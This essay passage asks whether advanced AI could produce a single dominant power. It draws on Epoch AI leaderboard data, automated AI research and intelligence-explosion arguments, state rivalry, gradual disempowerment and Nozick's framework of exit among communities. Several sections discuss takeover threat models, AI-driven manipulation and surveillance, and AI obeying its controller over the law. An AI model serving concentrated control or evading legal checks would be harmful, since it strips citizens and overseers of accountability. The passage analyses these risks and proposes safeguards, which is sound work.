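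Only the last condition would make a singleton, and meeting it takes more than a capable AI. To stop a rival in another country, the leader would have to find the rival's computers, disable or seize them, and survive any retaliation. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho complain that predictions about advanced AI often consider only how capable the models will be and neglect how hard the resulting technology is to build. The same objection applies to inferring control of the world from a lead on tests. A dominant company can also be far from supreme. The European Commission, for example, could order Meta to readmit its rivals to WhatsApp.

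### Whether size keeps a provider ahead

An AI system can become dominant through economies of scale. Training a leading model costs a great deal however many people use it, so a provider with more customers can recover the cost more easily and spend more on the next model. *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (Komaitis, 2026) argues that this makes AI the political opposite of the early internet, because the internet "enabled exit" while AI "deepens dependency." The internet ran on shared protocols that no company owned, so people could publish, organize and leave without permission. The leading AI systems depend on private data and specialized computers, and the companies behind several of them also own cloud services, search engines or social networks.

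Komaitis puts the chance that AI will do democracy more good than harm at "effectively zero", which is much too confident for an opinion piece without measurements. He also acknowledges exceptions, such as open models that people can run themselves.

The evidence so far does not show one company pulling away. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn, holding it for a median of about seven weeks.

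These figures count models, not companies. OpenAI's o1 took the lead from OpenAI's o1-mini in December 2024, and together the two held it for 194 days. OpenAI also made five of the six models with the longest leads. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, however small the difference, and acknowledges that several leads would last longer if it required a statistically significant difference. The index therefore shows that the leading companies have stayed close together, but not that a new company takes the lead every seven weeks.

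Epoch AI's scores from late May 2026 show how close they were.

| Company | Highest-scoring model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 |

The gap between OpenAI and Meta was about half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Spending more on computing did not guarantee a better model either. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with little more than 1 per cent of the computation that xAI used for Grok 4, and released it about half a year later with a similar score. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but the comparison suggests that a developer can catch up using far less computation. It does not show that a small company could take the lead, because a developer that follows others can learn from their work.

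Kimi K2.5 is also an open-weight model, which means its maker has released the weights and cannot take them back. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, or six months on a stricter test. A user who feared another withdrawal like that of GPT-4o could therefore switch to an open-weight model, though it would be a few months behind the best closed ones. Most people would need a company to run the model for them, but they could choose among several companies.

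Epoch warns that the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best systems, so a company could be far ahead without anyone outside knowing.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A small lead could become a large one if AI took over the work of improving AI. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives examples of AI already doing small parts of this work, such as helping to write code for new AI systems.

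Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automating AI R&D could compress years of AI progress into months or less. The paper's 22 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist. They cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced models, but Chan and colleagues think automation could add the equivalent of millions more because AI systems can be copied.

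Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on the returns to research, which economists write as r. This is usually defined as the number of times AI software doubles in ability when the total research behind it doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer, so progress slows. At r = 1.2, each takes 11 per cent less time, and at r = 1.9, 28 per cent less.

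The Chinese journalist 董 reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that the paper puts r, its measure of research returns, at roughly 1.2 to 1.9, based on past data from three areas of AI research. If returns stayed that high after full automation, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

A follower that stayed the same number of months behind could still fall much further behind in capability, because each month would contain more progress. The table shows how much progress some familiar delays would amount to at ten times today's pace.

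| Delay | Length | Progress in that time, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of open-weight models | 4 months | 3.3 |
| Average lag of Chinese models | 7 months | 5.8 |
| From Meta's WhatsApp ban to the Commission's order | almost 8 months | 6.5 |

In this way, an intelligence explosion could turn "modest AI capability leads into decisive ones", as Chan and colleagues put it. The last row shows that voice would weaken too, since courts, parliaments and panels would still work at human speed. But followers might not stay the same number of months behind. They could narrow the gap by automating their own research or stealing the leader's model, or fall further behind if the leader stopped publishing and releasing anything.

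An intelligence explosion may also never happen. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the researchers calling for state control say a shortage of hardware, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent it. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent comes from measuring its own work, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest. Epoch AI had models play a complex board game repeatedly, and in July 2026 it reported little evidence that they learned from experience, which a good researcher has to do.

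The record since 2024 is reassuring about competition while people still do most AI research, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen once AI did nearly all of that research.

### State power

A state could also create a dominant system deliberately by merging its country's AI developers, banning foreign systems at home and using force against rivals abroad. Epoch AI found that American developers had made every leading model since 2023 and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. At the present pace, that lead is far too short for either country to dictate terms to the other.

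A side that expected the lead to become permanent would have a reason to act before it did. Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. Such a conflict might prevent a singleton from forming, or its winner might become one.

States have also used their power to preserve competition, as in the European orders to Meta and Google. They can do this only while they are stronger than the companies they regulate. A state that owned the dominant system would have no regulator above it.

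### When rulers no longer need people

In the terms of Clark, Golder and Golder's game, a person in a singleton has no credible exit. She has no rival to join and could leave only by giving up a service she may need for her job, bank account and medical care, so the ruler can safely ignore her complaints.

The citizen's other protection in the game is that the government needs her. Suppose that her staying is worth 1.5 to the government, with 1.3 coming from her work and taxes and 0.2 from her political support. If AI takes over the work, her staying is worth only 0.2. A government that took a benefit worth 1 from her would then rather keep the benefit and lose her, even if she had somewhere good to go.

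*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen to people in general without a coup or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI replaces people in these roles, those who run companies and states will have less reason to keep people satisfied. Each replacement may look sensible on its own, because an employer or a government that refuses to use AI risks losing to one that does.

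Competition therefore does not solve this problem and may bring it on sooner. People could still have ten governments or providers to choose from when none of them needed more members.

Protest would lose much of its force too. Strikes work because the employer needs the strikers. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces did not attack a crowd of about 70,000 people, but machines might have carried out an order to attack. Rulers would also have less need to consult people. Unlike the early agricultural rulers Schoppa describes, a government with enough AI surveillance would not need a council to tell it how people were faring.

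There are good replies to this argument. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend large sums on them, partly because they vote, and a vote counts the same whether or not the voter is economically useful. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it stayed one after oil gave the state a large income that did not depend on taxing its people's work.

These examples show that a government can answer to people for reasons other than needing their labour. But pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and Norway needs its workers too. In both cases, human officials carry out the result of an election, and many would refuse to help a government that ignored it. If AI ran the ministries and the police, a vote would have the same force only if the AI put the law above the orders of whoever controlled it. Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to ensure that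 AI follows the law, and to give citizens and branches of government ways to detect and contest its unlawful use.

Another reply is that AI might make a government so rich that a benefit once worth 1 to it would be worth only 0.1. The government would then give up that benefit to keep a citizen whose staying was worth 0.2 to it, provided she could credibly threaten to leave. Otherwise, she would have to hope that the government was generous, and she could do nothing if it changed its mind.

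### Exit inside a singleton

A singleton could contain many communities with different ways of life. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep this variety on purpose, so that a mistake in one place did not ruin everything. People could then leave a community even though they could never leave the singleton.

The best-known design for such a world is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world by imagining it, and everyone in that world can leave by imagining another. If a man imagined a world where he was emperor and everyone else was his servant, the others would soon leave. A world is stable only if nobody in it would rather live in another world that would itself last if its members were free to leave.

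For the real world, Nozick wanted a framework of many voluntary communities. One might share all property and another might live by strict religious rules, but none could force its way of life on outsiders. A minimal state above them would protect people against force, theft and fraud, and would enforce contracts.

Nozick saw that real communities, unlike imagined worlds, would have disputes with one another, and that moving between them would cost money. Some would try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives or stop them from leaving, and their children might never hear how other people live. He recognized that somebody would have to enforce freedom of movement, but did not work out in detail how. His minimal state also has a territorial monopoly. He argued that competition among protection agencies would tend to leave one in control of each territory, the natural monopoly that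 Tucker denied.

In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) reconsiders Nozick's framework for a world with very advanced AI. He describes four possible futures, based on how well communities preserve their own culture and how easily people and ideas can cross between them.

| | People and ideas cross easily | People and ideas can hardly cross |
|---|---|---|
| **Communities preserve their cultures** | Many cultures, with freedom to move between them | Closed communities that nobody can leave |
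| **Communities lose their cultures** | One culture takes over everywhere | All cultures decay, and no new ones replace them |

Ramsahoye wants the top left. The most direct threats to it are takeover by one culture and communities that imprison their members.

A takeover could happen by force, if the country that won the AI race imposed its language and values on the rest. It could also happen through persuasion, with AI writing propaganda tailored to each person's weaknesses, or because one set of ideas spread better than all the others. People would still be free to move, but every community would be much the same, like the three carmakers in Schoppa's example.

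Communities could protect themselves by controlling what comes in, and AI would make this far easier because it could inspect every message that crossed a border. Ramsahoye also imagines states that use AI to shape their members' minds so that nobody wants to leave. That would defeat any legal right of exit, because nobody would use it. People's silence would then be even weaker evidence of what they wanted than it is in Clark and colleagues' game.

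The barriers that protect a community from takeover also keep its members in and deprive them of the ideas they would need to criticize it. Lowering the barriers helps both dissenters and would-be conquerors. Aaron Aggarwal calls this the symmetry problem in his article. He thinks a workable compromise exists only if the barriers can be selective, and he leaves open whether they can.

The line is easy to draw in simple cases. A community could block a foreign system designed to manipulate its members and still let them read about other places and go there. Most cases would be harder. Religious elders may sincerely regard an advertisement for city life as manipulation, while a young person who wants to leave may see it as the first honest information she has received. Someone has to decide between them, and the elders have an interest in the outcome.

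### Who guarantees the right to leave

Ramsahoye would give a democratic world federation the job of protecting each person's freedom to leave and enter communities. It would also give dissatisfied groups a way to found new ones. The federation would generally leave communities alone, but it could use non-violent means to break up any that locked people in. It would also contain cultures that tried to expand at others' expense. If defences against these cultures failed, he thinks the federation would have to exclude or even eliminate them.

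A federation needs large powers to protect people's ability to leave its communities. Suppose Mara wants to leave a community that holds her savings and controls her only AI assistant. The federation can help her only if it can find out what is happening there, overrule the community's leaders and make them release her money. A federation that can do this to every community can also misuse the power against any of them. If it wrongly takes Mara's savings, she has no other federation to join.

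Adding a higher body to guarantee a person's right to leave a federation would only move the problem up a level, because that person would then need protection from the higher body too. The series has to end with a guarantor that people cannot leave, and exit cannot hold that guarantor to account, however much choice exists below it.

Communities could avoid relying on a single guarantor by guaranteeing one another's members the right to leave. If one community locked its members in, the others could offer refuge to those who escaped or refuse to trade with it. Ramsahoye hopes for something like this when he says that each community should do best by keeping to the common rules. The arrangement could work while no community was too strong for the rest, but a decisive lead in AI would end that balance. The communities might also agree to keep people in, since all of them would lose taxpayers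 or believers if borders were open.

Where a single guarantor does exist, people can hold it to account through voice. A democratic federation could have elections, courts and a free press. Frey reached the same conclusion about bodies that only ran schools, and a world federation needs effective voice far more because its members can never leave after a bad election. They also need to be able to check that the AI systems carrying out the federation's decisions obey the election results.

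Ramsahoye endorses a project called the Internet Government, but it does not obviously meet this need. It would represent "perspectives, not people". It would classify the ideas that citizens submit and replace majority rule with a mathematical threshold for deciding when a proposal answers all "legitimate concerns". This might improve a debate, and a minority could gain from it. But whoever classifies the ideas and decides which concerns are legitimate would have great power, and people who disagreed would have no equal vote to remove them.

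Another possibility is to limit the guarantor before it gains its power. A founding law could let it open borders and settle disputes but forbid it to run schools, own news services or read private messages. Designers could build some of these limits into the AI systems it uses. Legal limits need someone to enforce them, however, and a singleton can by definition defeat any challenger. Technical limits might hold without an enforcer, but mistakes in them would be hard to correct. If a later generation can change the limits, whoever controls the changes also controls the guarantor, so people also need a voice in those changes.

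Such limits have to come early because a singleton would have little reason to accept them later. Chan and colleagues propose several that existing governments could impose on AI companies now, including auditors inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI's abilities grow and a way to shut down dangerous experiments. They also want governments to prepare international agreements to slow AI development if necessary, along with tools to check compliance. Those agreements depend on several parties still being strong enough to refuse.
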